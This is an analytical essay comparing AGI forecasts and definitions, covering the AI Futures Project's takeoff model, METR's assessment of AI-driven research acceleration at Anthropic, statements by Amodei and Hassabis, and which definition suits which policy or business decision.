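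| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace an AI company's whole coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Match the company's best researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, so that the company no longer needs human researchers |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
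| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The model measures these gaps in standard deviations. If a company's best researcher were two standard deviations above the median, a Superintelligent AI Researcher would be four above the best, or six above the median.

In the first stage, AI automates coding. The model extends METR's trend in time horizons to the length the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. The projected trend slows if growth in chips, investment or hiring slows, and speeds up as AI starts to help with research.

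The second stage automates research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. How long this takes depends on how good the AI's taste already is when coding is fully automated, how quickly that taste improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the company. The group estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI had improved from the level of a poor human performer to that of an excellent one on other measures. Research taste could easily take longer, since it is unusually hard to score.

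In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. Each new AI chooses better experiments, but each further improvement takes more work because the easy discoveries are gone. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on which effect is stronger. The group simulated what would happen if only research taste improved, with no more chips and no better coding. In the median case, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of simulations, the doublings would get faster.

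If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% longer than the last, five doublings take almost 45 months. If each takes 30% less time than the last, as in the group's earlier model, five take about 17 months. These calculations leave out the chips the company would also be buying, which would shorten both times.

The earlier model, from April 2025, also contained the mistaken assumption that improvements in software do not get harder to find. Correcting this, and giving early AI systems less influence on research, moved the predicted date for automated coding about two years later. These changes involved no new facts about AI, so the size of the shift is a good reason not to take any single date from the model very seriously.

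### The gap between coding and everything else

The first three milestones concern AI research, while TED-AI and superintelligence cover nearly all mental work. The model derives general ability from research ability through a conversion that the group calls "very rough". In effect, the conversion rests on the assumption that an AI that comes to excel at AI research will also become good at law, teaching and chemistry at some related rate. That may be true, but the model can't provide evidence for it.

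TED-AI is also a little easier to reach than its name suggests. In the model, an AI qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. Hardly any of those jobs involve creating a new style of music or a new theory of gravity, so an AI could pass this test before it met the full-breadth definition.

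Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated in December 2025 how soon superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder. His version of the model gave a 26% chance of less than a year and a 43% chance of less than three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% after considering factors the model leaves out. For example, AI might speed up chip design and manufacture, and companies with plenty of automated researchers could turn to projects that need less computing power. His median estimate is therefore between one and three years.

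Daniel Kokotajlo said he thought similarly and also moved some probability towards a faster takeoff. He trusts the model less for this interval than for the date of automated coding. He thinks the interval could be very short if automated coding comes late, because companies would have a huge number of chips by then.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project brought forward its dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030. The group's August update made only slight changes. In November, the forecasters concluded from a report on the AI company Anthropic that the loop was already running much faster than they had thought.

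### The doubling at Anthropic

METR, an outside assessor, reviewed Anthropic's records on training, computing power and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, after taking other uncertainties into account, METR put the acceleration at about two times and would not rule out anything from 1.3 to three.

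METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

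Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why in three steps. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power. If each contributed half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. If methods contributed two thirds, they have to arrive 2.5 times as fast.

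Second, researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra uses a standard economic formula in which research output *R* depends equally on labour *L* and computing power for experiments *K*:

R ∝ L^½ × K^½

With *K* unchanged, tripling *R* means multiplying *L* by nine. She allows for a smaller speed-up in methods too, which gives a range of about four to nine. Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers have to keep getting faster to maintain the new pace. This brings her guess to about ten.

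Cotra notes that her figure of ten is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees report. The match is less impressive than it looks, partly because her answer depends heavily on the second step. Tripling research output would take about five times as much labour if labour counted for two thirds of output, but 27 times as much if it counted for one third. According to Infobae, METR also treats the employees' answers as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly in informal polls. In May 2026, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, coarse questions and wording.

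If Cotra is right, AI has made Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as fast but has only doubled overall progress, because nearly all of the gain is lost to waiting for chips and looking for harder ideas. This result supports both sides of the argument about the loop.

A tenfold speed-up would also mean that AI helps with much more than code. Kwa, a METR researcher who says some colleagues disagree with him, has examined how other work limits the gain from faster coding. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can speed up the other half, even instantaneous coding would only double the researcher's output. To make the researcher ten times as fast, AI would have to remove at least 90% of the time the whole job takes, including much of the time spent planning experiments and understanding the results.

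### Other signs that the loop is getting stronger

Anthropic tracks how much AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026 it put the share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. Its own models made the ratings, so an independent sample would be more convincing. The share is also a poor guide to when it will reach 100%, because the company's researchers would naturally hand over the easiest work first.

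OpenAI claimed in the same month to have an automated research intern, meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days while people set the priorities. OpenAI next aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Such an intern may be very good at engineering, but its usefulness depends on people choosing worthwhile research questions.

Reports on other models and companies are less detailed. In the post *2027*, the newsletter writer therandomarchivist says that OpenAI's November documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra put the model in the company's "High" category for AI self-improvement. The post also quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop. These statements show that the companies take the idea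 seriously, but they contain no measurement to compare with METR's.

METR thinks the loop could continue to speed up. It saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Not seeing an obstacle is weaker evidence here than in an established field, where people have had decades to learn what usually goes wrong.

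### How much weight the doubling can bear

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, so they have to rely on METR's judgement. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even the researchers who saw it were very unsure what to make of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a reasonable motive for the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement.

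The size of the acceleration depends on the analysis. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace for different ways of handling the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. At 1.1 times, Anthropic would have made only about five weeks' extra progress over a year. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year's acceleration look larger than it was.

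The result depends heavily on models the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) observes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The scores of unreleased models make that account much harder to defend and raise the estimated acceleration from 1.7 times, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, to 1.9 times. METR, which saw those scores, confirms that the unreleased models exist, and three of them finished training between July and October.

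In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed an early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration in AI development. Cotra reports that Anthropic has since told potential investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. Cotra believes Anthropic has already met the threshold.

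The index's main limitation for comparing the two definitions of AGI is that most of its tasks have clear answers that a computer can check. Anthropic's models could improve at such tasks twice as fast as before while their ability to choose a research question or comfort a frightened patient improved at the old rate. METR's doubling is therefore evidence that the loop is speeding up progress on measurable work, but much weaker evidence that the gains are spreading to other abilities.

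McCandlish, summarizing METR's findings, also says that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If those contributions require a kind of judgement that AI acquires slowly, the need for people will keep slowing the loop at its most important steps.

### What the forecasters concluded

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, greatly changed their forecasts in response to METR's report. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November, every forecaster in the group expected one in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

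A Superhuman AI Researcher also has to be able to do all of an AI company's coding, so anyone who expects one in 2027 must expect the Automated Coder by then too. The April medians for the Automated Coder, mid-2028 and mid-2030, are therefore out of date.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because their model had forecast the near future badly. Only three months earlier, even its fastest version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Changing the model's settings may not be enough to fix an error that large. The group has started looking for the cause but has reached no firm conclusion. In the meantime, it has tried several methods of forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher.

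| Method | Forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's records of how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
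| Keep only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last date moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 by November is slower than is typical in simulations that match only the November figure.

All five forecast dates fall within about a year and a half, but the forecasts aren't independent, because most of them draw on Anthropic's own measurements or on METR's reading of them. If the estimated doubling is too high, or if AI is responsible for much less than 80% of it, several of the dates will be too early. The group acknowledges that employees may also be overestimating how much AI helps them.

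In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks some people who once ignored the possibility now treat it as the default. Small differences in how fast development accelerates can change the date a lot, so his disagreement with Lifland and colleagues may depend on a few months of data.

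Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal task horizon grew slowly suggests the opposite. That finding and the faster growth in Anthropic's index could both be correct, because they come from different companies and the index consists mainly of tidy tasks, while OpenAI's records contain whatever employees asked for.

### Whether the gains spread beyond code

AI's ability varies widely even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's usual tasks. The writer had expected a factor of only about four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's. Together, these estimates imply that the horizon is 40 to 60 times as long on the most checkable tasks as on ordinary company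 work.

Naam found a far larger gap between METR's tasks and company work, but it comes close to Redwood's estimate after the full adjustment for how much faster people work on a project they know. However, Naam thinks the gap is growing rapidly, and Redwood's writer doesn't.

This unevenness could help the loop start but also prevent it from finishing. Much of AI research consists of writing programs that either run or don't, and running experiments that end in a score. An AI that can complete very long tasks of this kind can be extremely useful to researchers while it is still poor at nearly everything outside the company. Its research ability would give little indication of how soon it could do other work, such as teaching a child to read.

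Kokotajlo argues that the remaining abilities would follow quickly. He thinks today's systems may be unable to learn continually or to learn efficiently from little data, two gaps that Hassabis also names. But he doubts that AI needs either ability to automate its own research, since it could use substitutes such as frequent retraining. He expects that research, once dramatically faster, would soon produce new kinds of AI without these weaknesses.

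The best argument for expecting the two definitions to give similar dates is that automated researchers could find out what is missing and build it. This doesn't require coding skill to turn into other skills by itself. Hassabis thinks one or two big ideas may still be missing, and ten times as much research effort might well lead to them sooner.

The argument is weaker for abilities that depend on slow feedback from outside the company. Automated researchers might find a way to train a model on a hundredth of the data, but a model learning which drugs are safe to take for ten years would still need some results from long trials. Forming a new physical theory probably depends on such feedback only in some cases. Einstein needed few new experiments to develop general relativity, but a theory of something that no telescope or accelerator has measured may have to wait until an instrument can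 measure it.

An AI could reach the Automated Coder milestone and still fail at the bookkeeping firm, where customers can't describe their problem. If the loop is strong enough, AI could therefore automate AI research before it could do the whole job of an ordinary software engineer.

### Two illustrations

The dates and speeds in these two examples are chosen only to show how much depends on the loop. Both examples assume that AI meets the software-engineering definition in January 2029, and that the remaining human abilities, including forming new theories, would take another 12 years of research at the pace before AI began helping.

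In the first example, the loop is strong. Research runs at four times the old pace for six months, eight times for the next six, and 16 times after that. The first six months bring two years' worth of progress and the second six bring four, leaving six years' worth. At 16 times the old pace, the remaining work takes about four and a half months, so AI meets the full-breadth definition in May 2030. A forecaster who chose the wrong definition would be off by 16 months, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in forecasting AGI.

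In the second case, research judgement and a shortage of chips limit progress to twice the old pace. Twelve years' worth of progress then takes six years and ends in January 2035. If the last ability also needs eight years of physical experiments, which can start only once the other research has finished, AI meets the full-breadth definition in January 2043, 14 years after it meets the software-engineering one.

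The physical experiments would matter even with a strong loop. Adding the same eight years to the first example moves its date from May 2030 to May 2038, however capable the automated researchers are, unless they find a way to learn the same thing without the experiments. This follows from the maximum formula, in which the slowest required ability sets the date.

METR's doubling fits the beginning of either example, because a doubled pace could be the limit or an early point on a steep rise. Lifland and colleagues' estimates, 1.2 times in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November, suggest a rise, but two uncertain points can't show where it will end. A better test would be to repeat the measurement at several companies in 2027 and add a second index of work that only people can judge. If both indexes sped up, the first example would become more plausible. If only the index of checkable work did,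 forecasters would have good reason to keep the dates for the two definitions far apart.

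## Comparing published forecasts by what they count as AGI

Current forecasts of AGI run from 2026 to 2050 and beyond, and some of the events behind them have little in common. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and build up a public record of accuracy, asks two questions about AGI. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to do four things:

- convince judges in a typed conversation that it is human (a Turing test)
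- answer at least 90% of a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns correctly
- match a 75th-percentile student in the maths section of the SAT, an American school exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

The question about the "first general AI system" has harder requirements. Its Turing test lasts two hours and includes pictures and sound. The system must also assemble a complicated model car with robot arms, average 90% on exam questions from many subjects with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. In July 2026 the site's combined forecasts were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Sarma and colleagues report that as recently as 2020, Metaculus forecasters expected AGI in about 2070.

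The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a much more demanding kind of AGI, one that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. An expert who held exactly these views would give only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the date by which they saw a 50% chance overall would be later. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

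Adam Khoja's forecast uses the ten-part scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, on which GPT-5 scored 57. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott published his estimate of when a company would publicly release a model that scores at least 95. He has since written that newer models made him more confident in that estimate.

Two other forecasts concern more extreme events. Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI and instead forecasts a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. To do this, they would have to run the power stations, mines and chip factories. Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, expects AI to surpass the world's best experts in almost every field and thinks this could happen within 15 months, according to UNIAN's *Доведеться жити на виплати*. He stressed that this was his personal view.

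The table lists the forecasts roughly from the least demanding event to the most. The order is partly a matter of judgement, because an AI system that excels at AI research might be unable to assemble a model car.

| Event | Forecaster | Date or probability | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the four tests for weakly general AI | Metaculus | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Do "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work end to end | Amodei | Might happen between July 2026 and January 2027 | January 2026 |
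| Match an AI company's best researcher and replace its human researchers | AI Futures Project | 2027, unless someone slows development | November 2026 |
| Pass the four tests for the first general AI system, robotics included | Metaculus | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Score at least 95 on the Hendrycks scale | Khoja | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 | October 2025 |
| Beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
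| Match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | 35% to 65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Work at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields | Amodei | 2026 or 2027, or not "that far off" | January 2026 |
| Surpass the best experts in almost every field | Lin | Possible by February 2028 | November 2026 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | AI Impacts survey | 2042 | December 2024 |
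| Match every human cognitive ability, including those of Einstein and Picasso | Hassabis | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 |
| Survive and grow with no humans alive | Cotra | Possible by early 2031, more likely than not by early 2036 | January 2026 |

More demanding definitions of AGI don't always have later forecast dates. Metaculus forecasters expect the least demanding event in August 2028, only a little before Hassabis expects one of the most demanding. The expert panel's AGI and TED-AI require similar abilities, but the panel's date is more than 20 years later than the one for TED-AI.

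Some of the requirements in Metaculus's question on weakly general AI have little to do with AI's abilities. The question limits how many SAT papers a model can have trained on. A model trained on much of the web has almost certainly read more than ten, so it could easily solve the maths and still break the rule. Someone also has to hold a suitable Turing test, and the contest the question is modelled on no longer runs. The forecast date may therefore be late because nobody will have run the tests under the right conditions.

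The forecasts were also made at different times, and the AI Futures Project changed its dates greatly in November. But in April 2026, while the institute was surveying its panel, Lifland already expected the Automated Coder in mid-2030. Adding his earlier estimate of one to three years between the Automated Coder and superintelligence gives 2031 to 2033, still well before 2050.

Forecast dates follow the order of difficulty much more closely when they come from the same people. Metaculus forecasters expect the harder of their two questions to resolve four years after the easier one, and the AI Futures Project expects its AI researcher no later than TED-AI. Across the whole table, the dates depend at least as much on who is forecasting as on what they are forecasting.

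### Grading Amodei's forecast

The window in Amodei's forecast for end-to-end software engineering ends in January 2027, and people may judge the forecast by different versions of what he said. *Safety vs speed* (Hindustan Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that a model "may be doing all of what software engineers do end to end", without the words "most, maybe" that appear in the World Economic Forum's transcript. In both versions he says that this "might" be six to twelve months away, which makes the forecast hard to refute, because if "might" means a 50% chance, either outcome would be consistent with it.

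On the weak reading, AI does most of the work. Measured by lines of code, this was already true at Anthropic in May, before the window opened, since Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged. *When AI builds itself* also reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025.

If "most" refers to working time, the evidence is weaker. Anthropic's employees report a 12-fold productivity gain, which would mean AI saves them about 92% of the time the same work would otherwise take, but METR gives those answers little weight. Records of ordinary requests at OpenAI and Google suggest much lower ability. Amodei was probably right about his own company on the weak reading, but nobody has shown he was right about software firms in general.

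On the strong reading, AI does the whole job without an engineer. This had not happened by late November 2026, and it would be very surprising by January. METR found that people still controlled the research at Anthropic. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, told CNN that engineers will increasingly work with designers and decide what to build, according to Infobae's *El creador de Claude Code prevé que los empleos de ingeniero* (2026). Choosing what to build is part of the end-to-end job, so people are still doing some of it.

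CNN also pointed out that the occupation still exists, though its tasks have changed. This is weaker evidence against Amodei, because a firm may keep engineers it could replace. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying that even when AI reaches the earlier milestones, "it doesn't mean software engineers are out of a job", since they can manage the work at a higher level. He expects demand for engineers to fall by 90% eventually, but only after those milestones.

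In the same interview, Amodei told Patel that AI had advanced about as fast as he expected, give or take "a year or two". By that standard, a six-month window was too narrow. If AI does the whole job by 2028, he will have been wrong about the date but much closer than most forecasters.

An earlier forecast of Amodei's had the same problem with wording. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He later called this "absolutely true" at Anthropic, then narrowed it to "many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concludes that the prediction had not come true, partly because the result depends on which code one counts. That judgement seems fair, since a listener would naturally take 90% to mean all of the company's code. Amodei could have avoided both arguments by saying in advance which records would settle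 the question.

### Hassabis's changing dates

Hassabis brought his predicted date for AGI closer during 2026 but kept his definition. In an April podcast, he gave AGI a "very good chance" of arriving within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. Marcus reports that he said "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year" at Stanford around the end of May. By October he was predicting AGI in two or three years, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).

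| When in 2026 | What Hassabis said | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| January, panel with Amodei | Still about a 50% chance by the end of the decade | Even odds by the end of 2030 |
| January, interview in Davos | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April | A "very good chance" within five years | By April 2031 |
| May | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October | Two to three years | October 2028–October 2029 |

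The size of the change depends on which January statement is used for comparison. The middle of the October range, April 2029, is over four years earlier than the middle of "five to ten years", but only 20 months earlier than the end of 2030. The two January statements don't fit together well, since someone who sees even odds by 2030 should not give a range that begins in 2031. The Free Press Journal (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier dates, and his loose wording is probably one reason.

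In April he said his view hadn't changed since 2010, when Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years. His May date is consistent with that. His October range is his first in this series to fall entirely before 2030.

Because his definition stayed the same, the change in his forecast must come from new evidence or a new judgement about old evidence. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes part of the change to progress in AI agents, which he described in May as practice for AGI. New evidence in 2026 included Astra's results on unfamiliar games and AI's answers to old mathematical questions.

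But this progress is little evidence about some of the abilities he considers missing. In April he still named the same four gaps, including continual learning, and said the gains from making models larger were somewhat smaller than they had been at first. Nobody has since shown a solution to continual learning. If he now expects one within three years, he is relying mostly on his judgement of how quickly researchers will find it. He may know of unpublished work at Google that makes this judgement reasonable, but outsiders can't check.

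Tom's Guide also reports that he acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. He didn't say he had changed his dates for this purpose, but his acknowledgment is a reason to give less weight to small differences in how he phrases those dates.

Marcus compares Hassabis's January forecast of "five to ten years" with his May forecast of "2030 plus or minus a year" and sides with the earlier one. He shares Hassabis's definition of AGI but thinks it will not arrive this decade, because of the missing abilities that Hassabis himself lists. Marcus is right that Hassabis moved the date while keeping the same definition and obstacles, and never explained which obstacle had become smaller. Marcus's charge of inconsistency is weaker, because he compares only those two statements. In Davos, the same week he gave the longer range, Hassabis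 also gave even odds of AGI by 2030, which fits the May date. It is also sensible to change a forecast when the evidence changes.

Cotra makes such changes easy to check by publishing specific forecasts and explaining why she changes her mind. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five. Hassabis could do something similar by giving a date for each missing ability.

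### Claims that AGI has already arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but that he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which is much vaguer than the charter's standard of "most economically valuable work".

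Astra arguably meets the vague definition, because it knows more than any person and solves many problems faster. The launch didn't show that it meets the charter's definition. According to Axios, OpenAI's examples included laying out a circuit board, building a 3D game and filling in a draft tax return from a wage statement. These tasks are varied and valuable, but an accountant also has to notice when a client has forgotten to mention a second job. To outperform accountants, Astra would have to do their whole job better, and it would have to do the same in occupations that make up most of the economy.

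On the published evidence, Astra hasn't met the software-engineering definition, because nobody has shown it running a product without engineers. It falls well short of the full-breadth definition because it can't learn continually and hasn't produced a theory comparable to Einstein's.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, had made a similar claim in March on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman defined AGI as AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and Huang replied that it was already here. He was thinking of something like an app that becomes hugely popular and then fades, and he gave AI agents no chance of building a company like Nvidia. An AI that founded a successful business would need several abilities, including judging what customers want. But Huang described a possibility and named no company that AI had built, so his example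 doesn't meet even Fridman's definition.

In January, Kantrowitz asked Hassabis about a suggestion from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the world had already gone past AGI. Hassabis answered "absolutely not" and said that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term. He also has an interest, because Google competes with OpenAI, but his definition gives a clear reason for his answer. After Astra's release, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that Marcus disputed that it was AGI.

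When Dean Ball made a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.5, Cotra replied that it couldn't run a profitable vending machine. She added that agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. She doesn't much mind if people call present systems AGI, because the systems are fairly general and fairly intelligent. She is more interested in the fact that many people who say AGI is already here would find her forecast of self-sufficient AI absurd. They use the term without expecting the consequences that made other people worry about AGI.

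### Disagreement that definitions don't explain

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. They say people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Language models drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' text, so its figures are worth checking against the original survey. The headline dates of 2047 and 2116 are correct. But when Sarma and colleagues compare them, they describe 2047 as the date for machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That wording comes from an older survey and sets a much lower standard than the 2023 question, which asked about every task. They also say that asking about the same event in different ways moves the date by 10 to 15 years, while Grace and colleagues found a difference of 17 years.

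The conclusion holds despite these mistakes, and the forecasts themselves are better evidence for it. Marcus says he shares Hassabis's definition, yet he rules out AGI this decade while Hassabis expects it in 2028 or 2029. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland, members of the same small group, forecast the same Automated Coder milestone with medians two years apart. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. They answered before OpenAI's September 2026 claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the seven problems.

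People also react differently to the same news. Lifland and colleagues greatly changed their forecasts after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had doubled. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz changed his only slightly, because he had expected something similar. He points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year.

Sarma and colleagues name three disputes that would remain even if everyone used the same definition of AGI. One is whether larger versions of present systems are enough to reach AGI or whether it needs a new approach. Marcus and Hassabis disagree mainly about this, including how soon a new approach will come if one is necessary. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence would come from training runs that cost at least $10 billion. If the resulting models do well at kinds of problems that weren't in their training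 data, the case for present methods becomes much stronger.

Another dispute is over how fast AI will improve once it can do most AI research. Measuring how much research AI has automated would help, but Sarma and colleagues warn that companies may need ever more automation just to keep progress at its old pace. METR's finding is useful because it is a direct measurement of the pace of progress.

The remaining dispute is over how quickly capable AI would change the economy. It affects the forecast date for AGI only if the definition requires AI to be in use.

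### Which definition suits which decision

Sarma and colleagues describe 2024 exercises in which participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with their definition of AGI and how much time they thought they had. It is often easier to start from the decision and ask which AI ability would change it.

Employers who hire software engineers, and students about to train as engineers, need the software-engineering definition and can ignore whether AI will found a new style of music. They also need to know whether AI can do the work of a particular kind of firm, because it may succeed at Anthropic well before it can handle an old banking system. A student who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will finish in 2030, so what engineers will be doing then matters most. Learning to find out what customers need and to judge whether software is safe to release looks like a better bet than learning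 only to write code.

Employers should measure how much AI helps instead of asking staff. Sarma and colleagues cite METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge how much time they save. People also use AI for fewer tasks than it could help with. UNIAN reports that Anthropic's economists found in March that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics, but people used them for only 33%. The economists found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, though firms were hiring young people more slowly.

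Both definitions of AGI are poor triggers for safety rules on automated AI research. AI may automate AI research before it can do the whole job of an ordinary software engineer, so a rule that took effect only when AI could do that job might come too late, and one that required the full range of human cognition almost certainly would. Regulators could instead use the share of AI research that AI does, or the pace of progress compared with an earlier period. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Regulators would want to act earlier than that, since writing and enforcing a rule takes time. They would also need an independent body to do the measuring.

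Some dangers don't depend on research ability either. OpenAI classified Astra as reaching its critical threshold for cybersecurity, although Astra doesn't meet the more demanding definitions of AGI. Safety rules for hacking or biological weapons should depend on a system's abilities in those areas.

Science funders need the parts of the full-breadth definition that concern discovery, but should consider each part separately. AI that solves stated problems makes mathematicians who pose good problems more valuable. AI that forms theories might produce more of them than existing laboratories can test, which would be a reason to build more. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis runs, raised $2.1 billion in 2026, according to Exame, but the drugs it designs will still need clinical trials. A funder who expects AGI in 2029 and cancels a telescope due to open in 2035 could leave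 AI systems that form theories without the observations they need.

Contracts are the hardest case, because a lot of money can depend on a disputed word. Under the October 2025 terms between OpenAI and Microsoft (OpenAI, 2025), Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud was to last until AGI. Its share of OpenAI's revenue was to last until an expert panel verified AGI, though payments would be spread over a longer period. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The revenue share was 20%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), so Microsoft would receive $2 billion from every $10 billion of OpenAI's sales.

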